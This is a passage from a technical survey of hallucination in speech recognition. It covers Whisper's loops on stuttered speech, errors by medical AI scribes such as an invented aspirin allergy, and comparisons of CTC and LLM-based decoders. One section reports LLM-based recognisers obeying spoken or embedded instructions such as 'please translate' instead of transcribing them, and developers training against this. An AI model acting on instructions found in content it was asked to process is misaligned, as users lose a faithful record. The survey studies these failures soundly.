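*J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) uses three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter, so long pauses are less likely to explain the hallucinations. Both researchers stutter, and Sridhar transcribed 2,621 clips by hand, 542 of them fluent. He also corrected a quarter of the existing labels, which often confused stuttering with ordinary hesitation.

Sridhar and Wu adapted the two-run method. They flagged a clip if its two transcripts differed greatly in wording or meaning, or if Whisper had added more than four words, and then checked the flagged clips by hand. The table gives the percentage of clips with hallucinations.

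| Speech | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| All stuttered clips | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| With prolonged sounds | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| With repeated sounds | 22.6 | 6.9 |

Repeated sounds, as in "j-j-j-just", caused the most trouble for both versions. Large-v2 often added stock phrases or long unrelated passages, while large-v3 usually added only a word or two. Both sometimes transcribed a stutter as a string of noises. When one speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth", large-v3 wrote "oink" six times. Sridhar and Wu say such output degrades the speaker, and they list it as a harm that earlier researchers had not described.

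They did not test why repeated sounds have this effect. The decoder may transcribe the first few repetitions from the audio, and these may then make further repetitions more probable, as in the loops described earlier. That would fit a clip of "all to" for which large-v3 wrote "oh" more than a hundred times.

The improvement from large-v2 to large-v3 may not be entirely due to the model. Sridhar and Wu ran large-v2 through OpenAI's service in 2024 and large-v3 through different software in 2025. Their check depends partly on differences between runs, so software that gives more consistent output would also lower the hallucination count. The three-second clips are also unusually hard. Both versions had word error rates of about 23% even on the fluent clips, so the hallucination rates may not apply to longer recordings.

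Large-v3 also left out more of what people said. It wrote "so just" for a clip that large-v2 transcribed as "So, j-j-j-j-j-just". That suits a reader who only wants the meaning, but a speech therapist may need a record of the stutter, and some people who stutter want their speech transcribed as they said it.

Transcripts of other groups with impaired speech can lose more than repetitions. *WhisperD* (2025), a study of people with dementia, reports that Whisper wrote nothing when a speaker's voice was too quiet and hallucinated when it could not recognize the words. In *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a test of newer speech models, most systems handled mild disfluency but still did much worse when it was severe.

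### Transcribing consultations

Doctors have begun using AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation published that October, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla's tool erased the audio, so nobody could later compare the transcript with what the patient had said.

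Burke and Schellmann also quote much higher rates than those in *Careless Whisper*, which Schellmann co-wrote. A researcher at the University of Michigan had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected. The figures are compatible because his is a share of whole meetings and the one in *Careless Whisper* is a share of sentences. At 1% per sentence, a meeting of 160 sentences has an 80% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Burke and Schellmann give no example of invented text in a patient's record, and note that the confidentiality of consultations makes the effects of such text hard to study.

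In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Nabla (2024) replied that it had retrained Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical recordings to suppress hallucinations. It said the transcript never goes straight into the patient's record. Instead, a language model uses the transcript to write a note, and a further check compares each fact in the note with the transcript and the patient's other information. Doctors review the result, and can keep the audio if their employer and the patient agree.

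That check can catch a fact that the language model added when writing the note, but not a sentence that the recogniser invented, because that sentence is already in the transcript.

In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Nabla (2024) reported that its model produced no hallucinations on 187 AphasiaBank segments. Its own reviewers compared the output with the correct transcripts in three passes. This is weak evidence, because the segments were ones on which an earlier version of Whisper had failed. By December 2023, Whisper itself hallucinated on only 12 of them, and none of the 187 is from a medical consultation.

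### Two places where a note can go wrong

An AI scribe can make errors in the transcript or in the note, and people who complain about "AI transcription" often don't distinguish between the two. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) explains that a speech recogniser first writes the transcript and labels who is speaking. It may get a drug name or dose wrong, or attribute the patient's words to the doctor, which can turn a complaint into a medical finding. A large language model then turns the transcript into a structured note. It may leave things out, add things or change their meaning, even when the transcript is perfect.

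*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) helps to tell these errors apart. The audit ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two received audio and the third received a written transcript, so any errors in the third product's notes must come from the note-writing stage. That product often left out the diagnosis. In one consultation, the doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, but the note gives the resulting advice without mentioning the illness. In another, the doctor proposes a thumb splint and immediately changes to a wrist brace, but the note records the splint as fitted.

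Some errors in the other two products' notes also seem to come from the language model. Both products' notes of telephone consultations included physical examinations. In one call the doctor says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. The note still lists the patient's rash as an examination finding. Misrecognising a few words would not produce this error. The language model probably rewrote the patient's description as something the doctor saw.

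Other errors could come from either stage. One product replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy tablet. The recogniser may have misheard the name, or the language model may have swapped it for a more familiar one. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. This error could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

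Overall, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one serious error. Fox and colleagues had two AI models try to refute every suspected error and counted only those the models did not refute. The figure depends heavily on how strictly the models judged. On a sample of the notes, they confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Two clinicians who checked small samples of the confirmed errors agreed with 32 out of 33. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe company's comparison, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians had written for the same consultations.

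### Scribes in the English health service

AI scribes are now common in Britain. Medical Economics (2026) reports a survey of 598 British general practitioners, 40% of whom were using one, on average in 60% of their consultations. In January 2026 NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, urged providers to adopt the tools. It published a list of 19 suppliers that, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), had certified themselves as meeting its requirements.

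*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several errors that patients have since reported to Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", so the record listed nerve damage that the test had ruled out. Another replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

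In speech recognition terms, these look like a deletion, a mishearing and a hallucination. But a language model can also drop a word or add an instruction while summarising, and the finished note does not show which stage caused each error. Finding out would require the audio and the intermediate transcript.

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 personal accounts. The accounts came from people who chose to respond, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do. Patients may also not know to look for errors, since nearly 90% of those who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used.

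The risks probably differ between patients. Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University whom Guillaud (2026) cites in *La transcription automatique en ses limites*, thinks errors are more likely when several people speak, the medical history is complex or the patient speaks little English. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, add patients with speech disorders or psychiatric illness, and call for continuing audits like those done on new drugs after they reach the market. One person with a communication disability wrote to Healthwatch England that the scribe's notes matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say. Their speech therapist had already written to the practice twice about their needs.

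## Nine recognisers given the same damaged audio

Nearly all the failures described so far come from Whisper. They could be caused by its type of decoder, or by something particular to Whisper, such as the faulty web transcripts in its training data. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala and colleagues help separate these explanations by running several designs on the same recordings.

Of the nine recognisers, Wav2Vec2-large is a CTC model, and Whisper small, medium and large-v3 are encoder-decoder models. The other five are LLM-based: Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR in two sizes, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, and IBM's Granite-Speech in two sizes. The recordings were roughly 43,000 short English utterances. About 16,400 came from Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud, and 26,470 came from Fair-Speech, in which speakers in the United States all read the same prompts.

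The researchers then damaged the recordings in four ways, each at three strengths. They added background noise, added room echo, inserted silence at a random point, or masked the audio by blanking out several stretches of it. The silence lasted 25%, 50% or 75% as long as the utterance, and the masking covered 10%, 20% or 30% of the audio. Masking removes speech, while inserted silence only adds a stretch with nothing to transcribe. Testing every combination on both collections took 216 runs.

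### Masked speech and inserted silence

The table shows what six of the recognisers did on Fair-Speech when 30% of the audio was missing.

| Recogniser | Word error rate, undamaged (%) | Word error rate, masked (%) | Inserted words, masked | Share of these in loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 11.5 | 57.8 | 51,797 | 86 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8 | 36.8 | 10,365 | 35 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7 | 33.9 | 1,353 | 3 |
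| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.6 | 35.8 | 4,552 | 30 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 9.0 | 43.4 | 7,689 | 49–57 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0 | 38.4 | 10,187 | 49–57 |

Whisper small produced 38 times as many extra words as Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, mostly by repeating phrases over and over. The CTC model's extra words were mainly phonetic nonsense, and less than 2% of them were in such loops. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the decoder drives the loops.

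Recognisers with similar increases in word error rate can insert very different numbers of words. The rates for Whisper large-v3, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Canary-Qwen all rose by 29 points, close to the rise of about 30 points expected from a recogniser that only lost the words in the masked stretches. But Whisper large-v3 inserted nearly eight times as many words as Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

The counts of looped words depend on how long each loop ran as well as how many clips had loops. Whisper could output up to 440 tokens per clip, so the roughly 44,500 looped words from Whisper small could have come from little more than a hundred of the 26,470 clips. The LLM-based recognisers had a lower limit of 256 tokens, which would cut their loops short. But that could explain less than a twofold difference, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B output only about 40 looped words.

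All nine recognisers used greedy decoding, so Whisper ran without its retries. This tends to exaggerate the gap between recognisers that handle the audio badly and those that handle it well. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, decoding settings that cut the error rate of Whisper small by 26 points cut it by only two to five points for versions fine-tuned on impaired speech. The loop counts therefore apply to decoders without such safeguards and would probably be lower in a finished product.

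Inserted silence had a similar effect to masking, although it removed no speech. Loops made up 57–60% of the words inserted by Whisper small, 31–43% of those inserted by Granite-Speech and under 4% of those inserted by Qwen3-ASR. The error rates of Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen barely changed, while those of Whisper and Granite-Speech rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. This agrees with the Krakow group's finding that silence around clean speech makes Whisper hallucinate, but also shows that some autoregressive decoders largely avoid the problem.

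Those decoders can also fail in ways that a count of extra words would not capture, such as translating the speech or obeying a spoken instruction.

### The cost of doing without a decoder

The CTC model avoided loops, but it was by far the least accurate of the nine on undamaged Fair-Speech recordings, with a word error rate of 32.2% compared with 4.7% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. On clean audiobook recordings, which resemble its training data, its error rate was 1.8%, as good as the others.

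It also inserted more words than any other recogniser on undamaged Fair-Speech. Its insertions came to between 4.5% and 8.7% of the words spoken, depending on the speakers' ethnic group, and no other recogniser exceeded 3.9% for any group. One reason is that a CTC model can break a word into pieces. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which tests recognisers on audio altered to make them fail, has a Polish example in which a CTC model turned "zbiory były obfite" ("the harvests were plentiful") into "z biory ble o bfte". With five wrong fragments for three spoken words, the word error rate is 167%.

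CTC's limit of one label per frame does little to prevent extra words, since the 500 labels for ten seconds of speech leave room for 250 one-letter words separated by spaces. In the same tests, one CTC model reached a word error rate of 171% on Portuguese, higher than Whisper's 164% on Arabic. But CTC's fragments stay close to the damaged sounds. Given an altered recording of a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late, Whisper instead wrote the Amara.org subtitle credit and thanked the viewer for watching.

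A language prior also helps a lot when the sound is poor but still present. On Fair-Speech with a strong echo, the error rate was 5.0% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 8.4% for Whisper large-v3 and 35.0% for the CTC model. With noise as loud as the speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of only 7.4%.

The LLM-based recognisers may have had an unfair advantage on Common Voice, because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which is in language models' pretraining data. Ginjala and colleagues argue that memorised text could not help under heavy masking, and that these recognisers still kept their lead there. This argument is weak, because a decoder that has memorised a sentence could use the remaining 70% of the audio to fill in the missing words. The concern applies less to Fair-Speech, whose prompts do not come from Wikipedia.

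### Compressing the audio

Granite-Speech looped even though its decoder, like Qwen3-ASR's, is a pretrained language model. Judging by the table, both sizes of Granite-Speech produced more looped words than Whisper large-v3, despite their lower token limit. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the looping to the way Granite-Speech compresses its audio. It uses a Q-former, a small attention network between the encoder and decoder that condenses many audio vectors into fewer. Qwen3-ASR passes its encoder's output on more directly, and the researchers place Canary-Qwen between the two. This ranking by compression matches the ranking by share of loops, which is under 4% for Qwen3-ASR, 30% for Canary-Qwen and about half for Granite-Speech.

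Compression could plausibly have this effect. If one vector has to represent the sounds of several letters or syllables, it gives less precise information about each token, and the text already written has more influence on which token the model chooses next.

However, each of the three levels of compression came from a different developer, and the developers also used different encoders, training recordings and language models. Any of these could explain the ranking. Loops also occur without heavy compression. Whisper gives its decoder one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, and Whisper small looped the most. A stronger test would vary only the compression within one system.

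Results under compression were also mixed on how evenly the recognisers performed across speakers. Between accents, the worst group's error rate was 1.8 times the best group's for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and 3.3 times for Granite-Speech-2B. Between ethnic groups, it was 3.0 times for Qwen and 2.5 times for Granite.

### Indian-accented speech

Common Voice includes 511 clips from speakers with an Indian accent, containing 5,154 words. Whisper large-v3 inserted words at a rate of 9.62% on these clips, compared with 0.96% for American speakers. Its word error rate was higher than that of Whisper small, a model about a sixth of its size.

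| Recogniser | Word error rate (%) | Inserted words | Of these, in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (CTC) | 25.2 | 92 | 0 |
| Whisper small | 17.6 | 166 | 3 |
| Whisper medium | 13.2 | 79 | 0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.0 | 495 | 213 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.8 | 35 | 0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 7.2 | 37 | 0 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.4 | 42 | 0 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.9 | 158 | 111 |

Ginjala and colleagues describe this as hallucination specific to one accent, but their uncertainty estimate suggests a narrower interpretation. They repeatedly sampled from the original utterances at random, with some clips appearing several times in a sample and others not at all. For Whisper large-v3, 95% of the resulting error rates lay between 9.5% and 43.5%, compared with 11.8% to 14.6% for Whisper medium.

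A few clips with very long loops would produce such a wide range, since the error rate depends heavily on whether a draw includes them. The lower end is also close to 9.4%, the error rate left after subtracting inserted words from the total of 19.0%. Whisper large-v3 was therefore probably more accurate than Whisper medium on most of these speakers but failed badly on a few clips. The 111 looped words from Granite-Speech-8B would fit into a single runaway transcript.

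Adding silence reduced errors for some accents and increased them for others. With added silence lasting 75% as long as each clip, Whisper large-v3's insertion rate fell from 9.6% to 2.6% for Indian accents. For speakers from England, it rose from 0.8% to 22.1%, and their word error rate rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. Whisper small's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its original value when the added silence lasted 25% of the clip, but longer silences had little effect. That group has 51 clips, or about 500 words at ten words a clip, so a single repetition loop of about 330 words could explain the whole rise.

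These swings make it doubtful that an Indian accent by itself causes loops. The accent may make the audio harder for Whisper to transcribe and so make a loop more likely, but testing that would require many more clips and a count of how many loop.

The ordinary errors are more consistent. All nine recognisers did worst on Indian and African accents, and on Fair-Speech all nine made the most errors on Black speakers. Decoders pretrained on standard written English did not generally widen the gaps between ethnic groups, although the researchers had expected that they might. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, while Whisper large-v3's rate for Black speakers was 10.2%.

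### Two ways of reading the same encoder

Ginjala's comparison includes only one CTC model, which was trained to transcribe on 960 hours of audiobooks, while Whisper small was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio. Their encoders also differ. The CTC model's lack of loops might be partly due to its cleaner training data. Frieske and Shi showed that mismatched transcripts can cause a recogniser to loop, and the nine-way test cannot rule out that a CTC model trained on the same web transcripts would develop faults of its own.

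A cleaner experiment would attach a CTC layer and an autoregressive decoder to the same encoder. Several groups have done this, but they report error rates rather than loop counts.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Wav2vec2.0 to Speech Recognition in Various Low-Resource Languages*, took an encoder pretrained on 1,000 hours of English speech and fine-tuned it on Mandarin. With 15 hours of transcribed telephone calls, the character error rate was 36.1% for a CTC layer, 39.8% for a one-layer decoder and 54.8% for a four-layer decoder. With 150 hours of similar speech, the gap between CTC and the four-layer decoder shrank from 19 points to two. They concluded that a decoder cannot learn to generalise from a small set of transcripts.

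Keren and colleagues had far more data for *Omnilingual ASR*. They started the CTC and decoder versions from the same pretrained encoders, and gave the decoder version a 1.2-billion-parameter decoder trained from scratch. The decoder version was more accurate on every benchmark they report. However, the CTC version often chose the wrong script for a language, and in one of the main comparisons they told only the decoder version which language and script to expect.

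The order changed for 32 languages left out of training, where the CTC version had a character error rate of 26.3% and the decoder version 31.0%. Neither was trained on German, so both misspelled "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), as "vas comt als nekstes" with CTC and "vas komt als nekstes" with the decoder. Giving a decoder version ten example recordings with transcripts in the new language cut its error rate to 14.4%, an option the CTC design does not offer.

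A pretrained language model can also serve as the decoder. *FastTurn* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when a speaker has finished. The researchers kept the encoder frozen and decoded its output with either greedy CTC or a small Qwen3 language model. They trained only the adapter between the encoder and the language model, which put the language model at a disadvantage. With the best adapter, it beat CTC on English audiobooks but did worse on Mandarin.

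The table gives character error rates, except in the last row, which is a word error rate.

| Test | Source | CTC (%) | Autoregressive decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, 15 hours of training data | Yi and colleagues | 36.1 | 39.8 (one layer), 54.8 (four layers) |
| Mandarin, 150 hours of training data | Yi and colleagues | 23.7 | 24.1 (one layer), 25.7 (four layers) |
| Languages with over 50 hours of training data | Keren and colleagues | 3.7 | 3.1 |
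| Languages with under 10 hours | Keren and colleagues | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| Languages not in the training data | Keren and colleagues | 26.3 | 31.0 |
| Mandarin, frozen encoder | Wang and colleagues | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| English audiobooks, frozen encoder | Wang and colleagues | 7.1 | 5.6 |

The decoder tends to be more accurate on familiar material with plenty of transcripts, and CTC when transcripts are scarce or the language is new. Haliassos, Mira and Petridis (2026), in *Pay Attention to CTC*, found a similar pattern with a recogniser that uses both the sound and a video of the speaker's lips. Its single encoder feeds both a CTC layer and an attention decoder. The decoder was more accurate on talks like those in the training data, and CTC was more accurate on longer clips and clips from other sources.

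Clip length mattered most. The longest transcribed training clip lasted about six seconds. With greedy decoding, the decoder's error rate rose sharply on longer clips, which the researchers attributed to compounding errors. Beam search with joint CTC scoring removed much of this increase, but the error rate still rose on clips longer than 16 seconds. The reference transcripts for these clips came from Whisper, so the exact rates are uncertain, but this uncertainty does not explain why the CTC and decoder results diverged.

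Haliassos and colleagues then changed the decoder's training. Their system learns partly from untranscribed clips, using text supplied by an earlier copy of the model. The decoder's error rate on unfamiliar videos was 24.2% when it was trained to match the CTC layer's text as well as its own, and 35.1% when it was trained without the CTC text. The rate on familiar material hardly changed (3.2% and 3.3%). The decoder's weakness on unfamiliar audio therefore comes partly from how it is trained.

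Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2024) address the objection about data more directly in *OWSM-CTC*. They trained a CTC model of about a billion parameters, the same size as an existing encoder-decoder model, on the same 180,000 hours of public audio in 151 languages. Because CTC labels each frame independently, they had four intermediate layers each make a provisional transcript and pass it to the layers above, so that the final labels can depend on a first guess at the surrounding text. The CTC model was about as accurate on short clips and three to four times faster. On long recordings it had a lower word error rate. CTC's poor results on Fair-Speech are therefore due in good part to the small and narrow training set of the model that Ginjala's group chose.

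The evidence that autoregressive decoding causes loops is mostly indirect. It rests on the decoder's formula and on the near-absence of loops in CTC models, including two larger multilingual ones that *TransferBreaker* tested. *Beyond Transcription* locates much of Whisper's looping in cross-attention, and Qwen3-ASR has an autoregressive decoder but loops little. Transducers can invent words too, so other inventions do not depend on this design.

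### Counting real repetitions

Loops add repetitions that nobody spoke, but Whisper also removes repetitions that people did speak. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found this in *Repetition, Not Length*, while studying whether text-to-speech programs, which read written text aloud, can say a word the right number of times. They needed a speech recogniser to count the words, so they first checked whether Whisper large-v3 could do it.

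One test used 27 short synthetic clips, each containing the target word once. Joining 4, 8, 16 or 32 copies of each clip, with a quarter of a second of silence between copies, gave 108 recordings with a known number of repetitions. Whisper returned no text for 60 of them. In the other 48, its median count was a quarter of the true number, for example two out of eight. The median count for a CTC model, a version of the Wav2Vec2-large in Ginjala's test, matched the true number. A smaller test in Spanish gave nearly the same result.

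The researchers had chosen the 27 clips by checking that the CTC model found the target word in them, which favoured CTC. The empty transcripts may also result from how the software handles audio longer than Whisper's 30-second window. In an earlier round, Whisper returned nothing for any recording with 16 or 32 copies, and those recordings would exceed the window if each clip lasted two or three seconds.

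Whisper did much better on the main test, in which programs read aloud sentences such as "The dog was very … big" with "very" repeated up to 32 times. For sentences with at least six repetitions, the CTC model counted exactly the requested number in 18.2% of the recordings, and Whisper did in 17.1%. The similar results suggest that Whisper does not always miscount. It had the most trouble when a whole clip was repeated many times with pauses in between.

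CTC also has trouble with fast repetition because it needs a separate label for the space between two words. When a program repeated "very" many times in quick succession, part of the CTC transcript read "VERYVERY VERRYYVERY". The words were there but ran together, which lowers the count.

Whisper also tidies natural speech. For *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language* (2024), Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues recorded 85 hours of Swiss schoolchildren speaking English, because a program that corrects learners' mistakes needs a transcript that contains them. One child said "invisible" twice in a row, and Whisper wrote it once. Whisper also changed another child's "it have a Lampe" to "it has a lamp". A CTC model that the researchers fine-tuned on the children's speech kept the second "invisible" and the "have".

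Without this fine-tuning, CTC had only a small advantage. Whisper large altered or dropped 47% of the children's marked mistakes and the best ready-made CTC model 44%, a difference no bigger than the variation between groups of pupils. That CTC model also had a higher word error rate, at 31% compared with 25%. Fine-tuning lowered the share of mistakes altered or dropped to 38%, even in a smaller CTC model.

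### Why a decoder can both loop and lose repetitions

A decoder that keeps no record of the audio it has already used can both invent repetitions and drop real ones. When several stretches sound alike, it has trouble identifying which one it has reached, as happened with "Michael colored" in the 2015 experiment.

Suppose a speaker says "no" eight times, and the copies are so alike that the decoder's probabilities for another "no" and for the end token do not change from one "no" it writes to the next. If another "no" gets 0.45 and the end token gets 0.55, greedy decoding writes "no" once and stops. If the values are swapped, it writes "no" until it reaches the token limit. No fixed pair of probabilities makes it write "no" eight times.

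In practice the language prior makes another copy of a phrase less likely at first and more likely after several copies. Written text seldom repeats a phrase, and people who transcribe speech often leave out repeated words, so the decoder may omit a real repetition. Once the transcript contains a few copies, the self-reinforcing effect that Xu and colleagues measured means the decoder tends to continue even if the speaker has stopped. Clear audio can correct either error, which is why decoders usually handle "no, no, no" well, and why silence and masking do so much harm.

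CTC avoids the choice because each copy has its own frames. The eight stretches of "no" produce eight groups of labels, so the model doesn't have to keep a count of how many it has already written.

The text-to-speech programs that Borodin and colleagues tested also leave out words and add extra repetitions. When a word had to be said eight or more times, six autoregressive models stopped early or said it too few times in 51.3% of cases, and looped or said it too often in 36.3%. For six or more repetitions, they got 18.2% of the repetitive sentences exactly right, compared with 94.3% of sentences of the same length that had varied words in place of the repeated one.

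Autoregressive decoding alone does not explain this, because one program that produces the whole recording at once had the same weakness. A second such program did no worse on repeated words than on varied ones, although it made many errors on both. Borodin and colleagues suggest that the two programs differ because of how they handle timing. The second assigns a duration to each unit of text, while the first works from a single total duration. Giving the first program the correct total raised its score from 43.3% to 76.7% for fewer than 12 repetitions, but did not help with 12 or more.

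Why a decoder loses count is less clear. Borodin and two colleagues had earlier proposed that repeated input draws a decoder's internal state towards a fixed point, so that the copies become indistinguishable. They tested this in five of the text-to-speech models by measuring how much small differences in the state could grow or shrink from one repetition to the next. The theory predicts that the differences shrink, but they could grow by a factor of between 21 and 348. The researchers rejected the theory for these models, but the result doesn't show whether it holds for Whisper. Even when a text-to-speech model spoke the wrong number of repetitions, a simple statistical model could still estimate the requested number from the internal states, so the text-to-speech models had not entirely lost the count.

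## Large language models as speech decoders

Kuang and colleagues tested four LLM-based systems for loops, deletions, unwanted translation and following instructions instead of transcribing. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Z.ai's GLM-ASR-Nano are dedicated recognisers. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio are audio language models, which transcribe when given a written instruction to do so and can also answer questions about a recording.

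### Translating, obeying, looping and deleting

Many people switch languages within a sentence. Suppose someone says "明天的 meeting 取消了" ("tomorrow's meeting is cancelled") and the recogniser writes the Chinese word 会议 in place of "meeting". The transcript keeps the meaning but contains a word the speaker did not say, which Kuang and colleagues count as unwanted translation. Whole sentences can also change language. In an example from *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026), a recogniser wrote "oh papa by that testing everything by the standard of wealth" with one decoding setting. With another, it wrote "o papá porque tudo é avaliado pelo padrão da riqueza", Portuguese for roughly the same thing.

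A recogniser can also follow a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a spoken "please translate", which the decoder carries out. For an audio language model, responding to speech is often the intended behaviour. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a clip in which someone types on a keyboard and then asks "What is this sound?" The model should reply that it is the sound of a keyboard, whereas a correct transcript would contain only the question.

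LLM-based recognisers can also get stuck in loops. In *Beyond Word Error Rate: A Switch Aware Evaluation*, Okocha and Grant (2026) tested eleven systems on 2,000 short utterances that mix English and Yoruba. On one utterance that was mostly Yoruba, Kimi-Audio repeated a short phrase until its word error rate reached 439%. A transducer wrote a short, wrong transcript of the same utterance and scored 100%. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Index-ASR Technical Report* that heavy background noise easily sets off long, repetitive output in LLM-based recognisers. They added large amounts of noisy speech to their training data to counter this. Deleting the repetitions afterwards is less effective. *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) reports that a clean-up program based on text patterns helped only a little, because it missed subtler inventions.

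In the fourth failure, the transcript is missing most of what the speaker said. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, one user asked why Qwen3-ASR returned only about 20 seconds of text for a two-minute file. The post does not show whether the decoder or the user's own software was at fault.

### Why a pretrained decoder can translate or obey

The decoder's formula from the beginning needs one more term for these systems. If u is the instruction, the probability of a transcript is

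p(y | x, u) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, u)

With a different u, the same network translates, summarises or answers. The formula does not distinguish audio to transcribe from a message to answer. Whisper can also translate, but the program selects the task with a special token.

For Qwen2-Audio, Chu and colleagues replaced the fixed tags of an earlier version with written prompts in ordinary language, because these helped the model to generalise and to follow instructions. They then trained it for conversation and audio analysis together, without a switch between the two, so the model must infer from the content which part of a recording is a command. Kuang and colleagues tested the version without the conversation training, but it had already learned its tasks from written prompts.

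The language model's training text is another cause of translation. After "明天的", most Chinese sentences continue in Chinese, so the model gives 会议 a higher probability than "meeting". The audio should correct this, but it may not do so strongly enough if the vectors represent what a word means better than how it sounds. Some evidence suggests that training can shift the vectors this way. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the encoder of a recogniser called FireRedASR before and after joint training with a language model. After joint training, information about speech sounds was harder to read from the vectors, and information about meaning was easier to read. The encoder of another system, Voxtral, changed very little in joint training, so the shift is not inevitable.

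A language model's prior can override its input even when that input is text rather than audio. *SpeechMapper* (2026) gave a Llama language model the correct transcripts of audiobook clips and instructed it to repeat them. It failed on nine sentences, correcting or continuing the text instead, for instance by completing a passage from the Bible.

The same model can fail at very different rates depending on how its instruction is worded. Okocha and Grant found that the chat version of Qwen2-Audio copied part of its instruction into 34% of transcripts in a test with 1,000 clips. A more direct instruction lowered this to 0.2% and reduced the word error rate from 136% to 103%. An instruction that explicitly forbade translation also stopped the copying, but the error rate was 140%.

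A decoder with broad knowledge of languages can also help with speech that mixes languages. In the Yoruba test, Kimi-Audio and the transducer had similar word error rates (66.2% and 66.1%), but Kimi-Audio was significantly more accurate on the words around each language switch. It correctly transcribed "mo love airports, but mo hate flying" (where "mo" is Yoruba for "I"), which the transducer transcribed as "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying". Both systems still got at least 97% of the Yoruba words wrong.

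Some developers train their models to avoid these failures. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that accepts background text, such as a list of names. Its developers trained it not to follow instructions in that text and to give a separate output for recordings without speech. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025), from another group at Alibaba, describes a final training stage that scores the model's transcripts. A transcript in the wrong language gets the lowest score, and invented passages lower the score in proportion to their length. The training data for this stage includes recordings of people repeating themselves at length, so that the model does not learn to delete all repetition.

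Such training has not removed the problem. Kuang and colleagues still collected hundreds of cases in which Qwen3-ASR followed a written or spoken instruction.

### Reranking the likeliest tokens by sound

Kuang and colleagues tried to prevent the failures during decoding, without retraining the model. Their method, Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking, gives each candidate token two scores, the usual log probability and a measure of how well the token fits the audio that the model is attending to at that step.

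To compute the second score, the method takes the attention weights that the language model's last four layers give to the audio vectors, averages them and scales them to sum to 1. With these weights wₜ,ᵢ it forms an average of the audio vectors eᵢ:

cₜ = Σᵢ wₜ,ᵢ eᵢ

It then applies the model's usual normalisation to cₜ and passes the result through the model's output layer, which normally turns the decoder's internal state into a score for every token. This gives a rough ranking of tokens by sound.

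The ranking is too crude to use alone, so the method considers only tokens whose log probability is within 0.60 of the likeliest token's:

log p(y) ≥ log p(y*) − 0.60

Here y* is the most likely token, and the margin is in nats (natural-log units). A token passes if it is at least 54.9% as probable as y*. The method writes the passing token with the best sound score.

The numbers below are made up for the step after "明天的" in the example.

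| Candidate | Probability | Distance from the likeliest (nats) | Sound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 会议 | 0.48 | 0 | −6.0 |
| meeting | 0.30 | 0.47 | −2.0 |
| eating | 0.02 | 3.18 | −1.5 |

Greedy decoding would write 会议. The method keeps 会议 and "meeting" as candidates, because both have a probability of at least 0.26, and writes "meeting" because it fits the audio better. "Eating" has the best sound score but is far outside the margin. When Kuang and colleagues removed the margin and chose from the whole vocabulary by sound score, Qwen3-ASR's word error rate on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points.

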